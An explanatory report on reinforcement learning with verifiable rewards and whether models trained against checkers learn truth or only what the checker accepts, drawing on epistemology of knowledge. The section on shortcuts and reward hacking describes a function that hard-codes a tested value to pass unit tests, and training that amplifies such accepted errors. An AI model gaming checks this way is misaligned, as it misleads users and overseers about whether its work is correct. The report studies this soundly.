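# Do models trained against a checker learn to track the truth, or only to satisfy the checker?

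## How a checker trains a model, and why the result is disputed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it write several answers to the same question. A checker accepts or rejects each answer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The checker, usually called a "verifier" in the technical literature, may be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, a set of tests for a computer program, a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal proof) or another language model. Developers now rely on RLVR for much of their models' skill in mathematics and programming, but people disagree about whether models trained this way learn to get things right or to produce whatever the checker accepts, which is usually but not always right.

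### From text to rewards

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on text alone, slightly adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a passage. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, as described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually full account of the team's methods. This stage took most of the computing and gave the model most of its knowledge. But it trains the model to predict text, and a common mistake can be as easy to predict as a common truth.

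RLVR comes later and trains the model on its own output. Because the model produces probabilities, two runs on the same question can give different answers. Each answer usually comes with a reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, uses the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The correct answer is 77.

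Suppose the model writes eight answers. Three end in 77. Two end in 78, because they count 1 as a prime, and the others end in 75 (no 2), 58 (no 19) and 86 (9 counted as a prime). The checker picks out each final number, compares it with 77, and hands out three 1s and five 0s. The average score is 0.375, so each accepted answer stands 0.625 above the average and each rejected one 0.375 below it. A widely used form of the update, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, divides these gaps by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

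$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here *r* is an answer's score, *m* is the group's average score, *s* is the standard deviation of those scores, and *A* is the answer's "advantage". The standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantage is +1.29 for each accepted answer and −0.77 for each rejected one. The procedure then makes the tokens in accepted answers more probable and the tokens in rejected ones less probable.

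When the checker checks only the final answer, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the three accepted answers also counted 1 as a prime and then dropped 1 in the addition, so the two errors cancelled out. All its tokens, including the ones that made the errors, would get +1.29, the same as the tokens of a flawless answer.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. Training keeps the changes small by capping how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and by penalizing the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

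The procedure can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this with a toy task in which the reward was 1 for producing a particular film quotation and 0 otherwise. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem, but a 1-or-0 reward gives none.

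### Kinds of checker, and how each one errs

The procedure has access to the right answer only through the checker, so the checker's mistakes matter. A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The rates below come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such mistakes.

| Checker | What it tests | Usual error | Rates |
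|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals a stored one | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2 | 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | Accepts wrong programs that those inputs fail to expose | Automated attackers found a known-wrong repair that passes on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark |
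| Proof assistant | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that does not express the intended problem | No single rate; an audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven |
| Model judge | Whether another language model finds the answer correct | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one judge on MATH-500 |
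| Rubric | Whether a judge model finds that the answer meets a list of written criteria | Credits criteria that the answer does not meet; the list itself may also be wrong | 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for a weak judge on medical rubrics |

Each family of checker tends to err in one direction, but there are exceptions. Of the tests that a language model wrote for software repairs, 61.9% were defective because they rejected the reference solution. One learned scorer of mathematical answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its family.

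Specialists describe these checkers differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the checker in mathematics and code as exact and places the problem in other fields. That is too generous for code, given the figures on unit tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes tests better, saying that a failure reliably shows an answer is wrong, while a pass means only that nothing has yet shown it to be wrong.

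The two errors also harm training in different ways. A false positive rewards an incorrect answer. A false negative withholds the reward for a correct one, which slows learning and can lower the model's final performance.

### Accepted errors, shortcuts and reward hacking

Lambert's chapter has a second example, a request for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Three tests check the result: input 0 must give 0, input 1 must give 1, and input 10 must give 55. Here is a function that passes all three:

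```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return 55
```

On a fourth input, 7, the function returns 55 instead of the correct value, 13. The function is an accepted error, which is an output that passes the checker but is wrong for the intended task. (The literature's term "false positive" describes the same thing as a mistake by the checker.) The function also comes from a shortcut, a way of getting outputs accepted without doing the intended task. Here the shortcut is to store the one large value that the tests check.

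Some of the errors a checker accepts come from real attempts at the task, not shortcuts. A function might calculate Fibonacci numbers from a closed formula in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and pass the three tests, but return wrong values somewhere past the seventieth number, where rounding errors become too large.

Whether an output counts as an accepted error depends on what the designer asked for. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the intended standard includes valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive too. The answer of 77, reached through two mistakes that cancel out, is an accepted error by that standard but correct if only the sum matters.

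Reward hacking is a trend during training in which the trained reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. It would be reward hacking if, before training, 40 of every 100 programs passed their tests and 38 worked on all inputs, and after training 95 passed and 12 worked. If 38 had still worked after training, the reward would have been inflated, but the model would have become no worse at the task.

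The update rule could make a shortcut more common. If seven genuine attempts at a hard problem fail and one stored answer passes, the stored answer receives an advantage of +2.65. Gupta and Joshi note that the group-relative update amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. How often models find and adopt such shortcuts during training is an empirical question.

### Where the method came from and where it stands

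Lambert traces the practice of training language models with a check on the answer to work from 2022 and 2023, before the method had its present name. The current form developed over about a year. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced the comparison with the group's average, sampling 64 answers per question. Its scores came from a learned reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. That November, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with a simple checking function and coined the term RLVR. It used an older update rule and reported an early warning sign that the model's average score across benchmarks tended to be lower the further training took it from its starting point.

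The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two parts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on text and then directly with RLVR. The model generated 16 answers per question and received rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

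Training against a checker is now a standard part of building a model. For *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, the K2 Team trained separate versions in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged them. A checker scored the outcome in each domain. *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also gives reinforcement learning a prominent place in the training that follows the text stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the method's appeal to developers. A program could unambiguously check the answer to every training question, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. Leading companies also want large supplies of tasks with checkers attached, called "environments". Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say these are central to how such companies train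 their models, and cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

### The question

The reward depends on whether the checker accepts an answer, but the designer cares about truth, such as whether a sum is correct or a program works. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes rewards from a fixed program as hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". The claim depends heavily on that condition, and meeting it does not show what the model has learned.

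Suppose one model tracks the truth, meaning that its answers depend on the facts and would differ if the facts differed, while a second model's answers depend on what the checker accepts. On questions where the checker accepts all the right answers and no others, the two models can earn identical scores however many they answer, so the training score doesn't show which one tracks the truth. On questions where the checker errs, the second model scores higher, so the training score is misleading.

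Results on new problems only partly settle the question. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so a match with the answer key is very good evidence that the answer is right, and R1-Zero's rise to 77.9% means it solved many more problems than before. The score does not show what the model would do when a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Outside mathematics and code, even the inference from a higher score to more correct answers is shaky. Arunkumar and colleagues observe that developers in those areas do not measure how far the checker departs from the real objective, so they cannot tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or a hack.

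The dispute is therefore about what kind of disposition the training leaves behind. A system has an epistemic competence if it has a stable disposition to get things right in a given domain and gets them right because of that disposition. Whether a model can have one depends partly on experiments and partly on an old philosophical argument about what knowledge requires beyond reliable output. The competence view is that training against a checker can give the model an epistemic competence of its own, which it keeps when the checker is gone. The checker-satisfaction view is that such training produces only outputs that meet an external criterion, however often those outputs are also true. The combined-system view is that the power to detect and correct error belongs to the model together with the checks that run alongside it, not to the model alone.

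## What knowledge is thought to require beyond reliable output

Most philosophers agree that a true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock that reads twelve and concludes that it is noon. The conclusion is true and clocks are generally reliable, but this one stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so the person was right by luck. Edmund Gettier made the problem famous in 1963 with cases of his own, and much work on knowledge since then has tried to explain what rules out that kind of luck.

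Four of the resulting accounts are relevant to models trained against a checker, and one example can illustrate all four. A model has been trained on three-digit addition with RLVR, using a program that compares each answer with the correct total. Given 347 + 586, a sum that was not in its training, it correctly answers 933. It might have added column by column, carrying a 1 only when a column reached ten. Or it might have followed a faulty rule that always carries a 1 into the tens and hundreds columns. This sum needs both carries, so the faulty rule also gives 933, but on 312 + 425 it gives 847 instead of 737. If every training sum needed both carries, the checker would accept every answer from either procedure.

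Real networks may do something messier than either. The accounts are also about beliefs, and whether a model has beliefs is a separate question. I will assume for now that the answer 933 expresses a belief.

### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) started from bad ways to form beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization. These often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, a view now known as process reliabilism. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Even good reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises, so for reasoning he required only "conditional reliability", meaning that the conclusions are mostly true when the premises are.

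Goldman was writing about justification, which he took to be necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable process.

Whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Goldman's example is Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, because mathematical truths are necessary, but it is still unjustified. Likewise, we can't judge the model by whether the total 933 is correct. We have to look at how often the procedure that produced it gives correct totals.

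Goldman also decided, "with some hesitation", to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. By the same rule, the model's process includes the network's own calculation, but not the checker that trained it or a calculator program running beside it.

### Nozick's two conditionals

Goldman's test is global, since it concerns a process across all its uses. Other accounts are local, a contrast drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, and look at what would have happened in situations close to the actual one. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, kept truth and belief as his first two conditions and added two conditionals:

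$$(3)\quad \neg p \;\rightarrow\; \neg B(p)$$

$$(4)\quad p \;\rightarrow\; B(p)$$

Here *p* is the statement, *B(p)* means that the person believes it, and the arrow means that if the first were true, the second would be too. The two conditions are that the person would not believe *p* if it were false, and would believe it if it were true, considering only situations similar to the actual one. Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions.

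Condition (3) rules out the stopped clock as a case of knowledge, because the person would still have believed it was noon if it had been five to twelve. Nozick illustrates condition (4) with a case from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, but then all of them falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the original report. Nozick holds that this person does not know the dictator was killed, because anyone who saw the denials would have stopped believing the report.

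Condition (3) cannot test beliefs about arithmetic, because there is no situation in which 347 + 586 comes to something else. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, point out that on the standard logic of such conditionals, any belief in a necessary truth meets (3), however the believer came by it. Nozick accepted that (3) does not apply to necessary truths, so for them only (4) can distinguish knowledge from mere true belief.

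For the model, (4) requires a stable answer. It should still answer 933 on another run, with the two numbers in the other order, or after a user insists that the total is 923. A model that always carries could meet this requirement, since its rule gives 933 for this sum every time. In arithmetic, testing whether answers depend on the facts requires changing the question. If 586 becomes 512, the right total falls to 859, but the faulty rule gives 969.

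### Safety, and a helpful demon

A belief is "safe" if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Safety resembles Nozick's condition (3) but reverses the conditional. In Ernest Sosa's early version, if the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. Defenders differ over how much error to allow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few in situations that are close but not very close.

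The simple form of the safety condition has the same trouble with mathematics. Roland and Cogburn describe Sam, whose damaged calculator calls every number prime. Sam happens to enter 131,071, which is prime, and believes the result. That belief could not have been false, so it counts as safe even though the calculator is useless.

Williamson and Pritchard both respond by assessing the method instead of the single belief. Sam's method could easily have led to a false belief about another number, so Sam does not know. This is the version of safety that is useful for the arithmetic model. The model's procedure is safe if it gives the right answer to every sum the model could easily have received in place of 347 + 586. The faulty rule fails this test if those include ordinary sums, but passes if the model only ever receives sums that need both carries.

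Roland and Cogburn then add a benevolent demon who makes sure that Sam's broken calculator shows only correct answers. The method now could not easily lead Sam into error, but it still seems wrong to credit Sam with knowledge. Software that silently replaces a model's wrong totals before anyone sees them would play the same role as the demon. The totals that reach the user could not easily be wrong, even if the model were unable to add.

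Goldman considered a similar demon in 1979, one that arranges the world so that wishful thinking comes true. He was unsure what to conclude, but one of his suggestions was to judge a process only by how well it does when nobody is manipulating the environment to suit it. By that standard, we could learn nothing about a model from its accuracy behind such a filter.

### Apt belief

Sosa later gave up the simple safety condition. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compared a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind pushes the arrow off course, and a second gust pushes it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the skill does not explain the hit. Sosa holds that knowledge, or at least the basic kind he calls animal knowledge,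 is apt belief.

A model's errors can offset each other, as the two gusts do. Suppose a model adds well but miscopies both numbers into its reasoning trace, writing 347 as 357 and 586 as 576. It adds these correctly and gets 933, which is also the sum of the original numbers. The model added skilfully, but its answer is accurate only because the two copying errors cancel.

On Sosa's account, the question is whether 933 is right because the model can add. His account handles the demon case better than safety does, since the demon explains Sam's success and Sam's abilities do not. It is also close to the epistemic competence at issue in the dispute over checkers. Its weak point is the word "because", since an answer always has many causes and Sosa gives no formula for how much the competence must contribute.

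Pritchard combined safety with an ability condition. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that the combination still fails for necessary truths. Philosophers therefore still disagree about how to exclude luck in mathematics, where training against a checker has worked best.

### Norman and Truetemp

Some philosophers think reliability is the wrong test for knowledge. In a 1980 example, Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day the power leads Norman to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks the belief is still irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch.

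Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp example raises the same problem with a machine. A surgeon secretly gives Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees but has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer denies that this is knowledge. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts clairvoyance among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory.

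A model that has learned to add could easily be like Truetemp. Training teaches it to give correct totals but doesn't guarantee that it has any indication of how reliable its answers are.

Externalists, who hold that what turns true belief into knowledge can lie outside the believer's awareness, have several replies. Goldman's original paper already contained one. He imagined Jones, whose parents falsely but convincingly explain that Jones's memories of being seven are the product of amnesia. The memories are genuine and reliable, but Jones is still wrong to ignore the evidence. Goldman therefore also required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have removed the belief if used. In 1986 he applied this idea to Norman, who should have reasoned that if he were really clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed some sign of it by now. The arithmetic model might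 be able to check its answer by subtracting 586 from 933 and seeing whether the result is 347. If it can, and the check would have overturned a wrong answer, its failure to check counts against that answer.

Goldman later gave a different explanation, that people keep a mental list of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs. They disapprove of clairvoyance, so Norman's belief seems unjustified to them however reliable it is. Jack Lyons focused on the origin of the ability. Ordinary perception developed through learning, but Truetemp's implanted device did not. On this view, there would be a stronger case that a trained model's beliefs are justified than that Truetemp's are, although automatically updating a network's weights may not count as learning in Lyons's sense.

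Another reply appeals to animals and small children, who have no views about where their beliefs come from. Goldman thought it obvious that they can still have justified beliefs. Anyone who denies knowledge to a model because it cannot vouch for its own reliability has to explain why a dog can know where its food is. BonJour's side can answer that a dog, unlike a model, does not give people answers to rely on.

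### Which process is the reliable one?

Goldman himself raised the next problem, known as the generality problem. The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. If the description is so narrow that it fits only one occurrence, the process counts as either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

The faulty carrying rule, for example, gives the right total only when both the units and the tens need a carry. Two random units digits add up to ten or more in 45 of 100 cases, and two random tens digits plus a carried 1 do so in 55 of 100. The rule's success rate is therefore 0.45 × 0.55, or just under 25%, over all three-digit sums, but 100% over sums that need both carries. 347 + 586 belongs to both groups, and the model performs the same steps in each case.

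Goldman could not give a precise rule for choosing how to describe a belief-forming process. He noted that people ordinarily describe processes broadly, and suggested that the relevant processes should not depend on the content of the beliefs that go into them, which excludes "believe whatever the Pope asserts". James Beebe proposed in 2004 that the algorithm a thinker uses should help determine which process is relevant. This idea is promising for language models, because researchers can study a network's internal workings in ways they cannot study a person's. But even a fully understood algorithm has no success rate until someone decides which problems to count.

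That decision matters a great deal for a model trained against a checker. A high training score nearly settles whether the model is reliable if the relevant sums are like those in training, but it may show very little if they are all the sums a user might reasonably ask about.

### What a reliable source adds

Linda Zagzebski objects that reliability adds no value to a true belief. A good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a true belief likewise seems no better for having come from a reliable source. Yet most people think knowledge is better than merely being right. If both claims are right, knowledge cannot just be true belief from a reliable source. The answer 933 is equally correct whichever carrying rule produced it, and a user who needs only that total loses nothing if the rule was faulty.

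The main answer is that knowledge is an achievement. People value a hit that comes from an archer's skill more than a lucky hit, even though the arrow lands in the same place. Sosa and John Greco hold this view, and Zagzebski also gives the believer credit for reaching the truth. It is harder to see why anyone should care about a model's achievements for their own sake.

Goldman and Erik Olsson gave a more practical answer in 2009. Someone who has reached a true belief by a reliable process will probably be able to use that process again, so more true beliefs are likely to follow. On this view, the extra value of knowledge lies in future answers rather than the present one. This fits the model well, because its carrying rule matters to someone who is about to ask for 312 + 425, even if it makes no difference to the person who asked for 347 + 586.

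### Does a model have beliefs?

All of this applies only to a model that has beliefs, or something that can take their place. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world. They deny that this is enough for the model to have beliefs, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

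Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs differ from other mental states in having truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant when they are not has made a mistake, whereas someone who only imagines it has not. Training on text sets a different standard for a model's internal states, which is whether they help predict the next token. A false picture of the world would be an improvement if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained only on text generally have no beliefs, except possibly when developers chose the text because it was true.

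Later training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, the training selects internal states partly for what they contribute to truthfulness, and being true can become part of those states' function. Hofweber and colleagues discuss human ratings, but their argument also applies to a checker that rewards correct sums. They also raise a doubt that applies in both cases. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth, and a checker likewise rewards what it accepts. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports a similar argument that later training can give internal states functions concerning the world, because it selects for factual accuracy.

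Experiments with Othello-GPT give decent evidence that some networks represent the things they deal with. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) draws on these experiments, in which other researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A simple classifier could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered that activity to change a square, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet the leading conditions for representation. They leave open whether models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act and the evidence for those is inconclusive.

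Detecting a belief is harder than detecting a board position. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. They had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

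Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set a lower standard for attributing knowledge. They argue that the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and knowledge to models is a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, because these states, unlike consciousness, can be understood in an undemanding way. Their example of such evidence is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. They add that a failure does not always count against attributing knowledge. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than as individual letters.

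Another option is to look for knowledge that does not require belief in the full sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could have it. Budding argues that features of language models satisfy his three constraints: semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Arithmetic illustrates the last constraint. Roughly, a model has tacit knowledge of a carrying rule if a single internal mechanism does the carrying in every sum the rule covers, and not if it has a separate association for each pair of numbers. Such a mechanism would show that the model has a general procedure, but not that the procedure is correct, since a faulty rule can be just as systematic.

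The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguish the "instrumental knowledge" that language models gain by learning to generate the next word from the "worldly knowledge" that people have. Worldly knowledge rests on structured models of how things are and how they work. Yildirim and Paul treat the gap as a matter of degree, and ask how much of this structure a model recovers as it learns its task. On this view, a model could have instrumental knowledge of some arithmetic while having only part of the structure that makes addition work.

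Philosophers and computer scientists are divided over whether language models know things. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% yes. More people in each group, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, said that such models could know things in principle.

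The two groups also prefer different definitions. About half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, and about half of the philosophers disagreed. The philosophers' most popular definition, with 62% in favour, was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. Sosa's view is of this kind. This definition is also one of the hardest to test, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to test it on a language model is an open question.

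The survey paper gives an example in which whether a model knows something depends on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, but it does know this if knowledge only has to support mostly correct predictions. The survey predates most of the training described in this report, and a poll cannot settle what knowledge is, but the results do show that two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows something.

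### What would count as evidence

The accounts are more useful as guides to what to test. For the model that answered 933, each points to a different experiment.

| Account | Evidence that the model tracks the truth | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | High accuracy over the full range of sums, including kinds that were rare in training | Accuracy that falls sharply when the pattern of carries changes |
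| Nozick's condition (4) | The same correct answer across repeated runs, rewordings and false objections | A switch to 923 when a user insists on it |
| Safety of the method | No errors on the sums that the model could easily have received instead | A wrong total on a neighbouring sum from the same procedure |
| Apt belief | Correct totals that depend on a working mechanism for addition | Correct totals that depend on errors cancelling out, or on corrections from outside |

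Testing the first three takes only more questions and a reliable way to mark the answers, but testing aptness requires looking inside the network. Millière and Buckner describe the general method, using grammar as their example. To apply it to addition, researchers would search for internal activity that encodes whether the tens column carries, then switch it from yes to no while leaving the rest unchanged. If the answer changes from 933 to 833, the model was using that carry to reach its total. If the answer stays the same, the model reached its total some other way.

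BonJour and Lehrer would want more, such as a model whose confidence is high when its procedure is working and low when it is not. In all these tests, the checker has judged every sum correctly. When a checker accepts some wrong answers, researchers can also examine what the model does on questions where the accepted answer differs from the true one.

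## The case that training against a checker builds real competence

Defenders of the competence view can admit that checkers make mistakes. They only need to show that repeatedly rewarding a model for answers a checker accepts can teach it an ability that extends beyond those answers.

### Knowledge through selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that knowledge grows the way Darwin thought species change. Variants arise, most are eliminated, and the rest are preserved. Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention. According to *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* (Heintz, 2018), he took it to be the single principle behind natural history, individual thought and the history of science. On this view, a hawk's eye suits the physics of light even though nothing that produced it understood optics.

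Variation is blind, though not necessarily random, when the factors that determine whether a variant survives have no influence on whether it appears. For example, a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the animal.

Each part of Campbell's process has a counterpart in RLVR. The model's sampling supplies the variants, the checker selects among them, and the adjustment to the network retains the result. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that RLVR is a genuine case of the process and that the resulting knowledge belongs to the system. It rejects the idea that a model's discoveries only recombine its training text, or fall back on that text's most typical continuations, so that the credit belongs to the text's writers. Debate over that idea intensified after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved several open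 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The addition model shows why selection might change who deserves the credit. Suppose that after training on text alone, it answers 347 + 586 with 933 one time in five and with various wrong totals otherwise. The people who wrote the text supplied both the right and wrong answers without sorting them. Whoever wrote the answer key sorted them, but only for the sums in the key. If the trained model then correctly adds two numbers that appear in neither the text nor the key, it is hard to credit anyone but the model with that ability. RLVR changes the network that produces the answers rather than just storing the accepted ones, so it changes the answers to other sums as well.

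The resemblance to evolution extends to the mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives the standard equation for how a variant's share of a population changes in one generation:

$$p_i' = p_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *p* is the share of variant *i*, *w* is its fitness and *w̄* is the population's average fitness. A variant spreads exactly when its fitness is above average. Similarly, the group-relative update in RLVR reinforces an answer only when its score is above the group's average.

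Heintz doubts that Campbell's account fits human thought. Scientists do not generate ideas blindly, because the knowledge that leads someone to an idea also helps the idea succeed. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness in mechanics was part of why it spread. The same doubt applies to language models, whose guesses are not blind either. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models revise their own designs, describes the variation in such systems as "semantically directed", because the model uses what it already knows to propose changes.

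This complicates the argument about credit. RLVR works because the model's guesses are already good enough for some to pass, and the better they are, the more of the final ability seems to come from the training text. Campbell allowed for "shortcuts", such as heuristics and innate knowledge, that narrow the search, and held that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection had produced them. A defender of the ICML paper's position could treat the training text as one of these shortcuts. But then the text deserves some of the credit, and the knowledge belongs to the system only in part.

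A more serious difficulty is that selection favours whatever scores best, which may not be an ability to track the truth. The encyclopedia discusses a simple model of an organism that must respond to one of two states of its environment, using an imperfect detector. A similar case in training would be a set of yes-or-no questions where the right answer is "no" 95% of the time. Always answering "no" scores 95%, so selection prefers it to a procedure that examines each question and gets 90% right, even though the checker never makes a mistake. If half the answers were "yes", always answering "no" would score only 50%, and selection would strongly prefer the procedure that examines each question. So whether selection produces competence depends partly on the questions.

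The result also depends on the selector. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models adaptation in AI systems, finds that when the evaluation has the wrong target, more search can bring a system to that target faster without correcting the error. Campbell's theory supports the claim that RLVR can create an ability that nobody designed, but we need a further argument to show that it is an ability to get things right.

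### How selection could give a model's states a function

A model can be right or wrong about a sum only if something inside it represents the sum. Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, use selection to explain how one thing can represent another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and most proponents take a thing's function to be the effect it was selected for. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it fails to perform that function and so misrepresents.

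In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this to language models. They set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet, even for a model that has only received text, because the text was written by people who deal with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because other people's testimony connects them to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can connect a model to uranium in the same way.

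The second condition is harder to meet through text prediction alone. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that text prediction does not select against falsehoods that are likely to appear in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière are somewhat more hopeful about narrow domains such as board games, but their main argument concerns later training in which people reward factual accuracy, as does the argument Hofweber and colleagues make about belief. Under such training, an internal state that helps the model give true answers persists because of the information it carries, and so acquires the function of carrying it.

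The same reasoning applies to training against a checker. Suppose a pattern of activity in the addition model registers whether the units column has reached ten. If RLVR strengthened that pattern because it led to correct totals, then its function is to register the carry. When the pattern is active for 312 + 425, where no column reaches ten, it fails at that function, and the model has made a mistake of its own. Without such a function, the answer 847 would only be an output that people do not want.

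Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that fine-tuning is too marginal a part of training to make a model a source of meaning in this way, since the text stage usually takes far more time, money and computing. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a reply in their discussion of an imaginary "Swamp LLM", an untrained network that by coincidence has the same internal numbers as a trained one. They hold that its states are about nothing because it has no history, but that even brief training would begin to give those states functions. If they are right, the small size of the fine-tuning stage is no objection. RLVR has also become a much larger part of training since this debate began.

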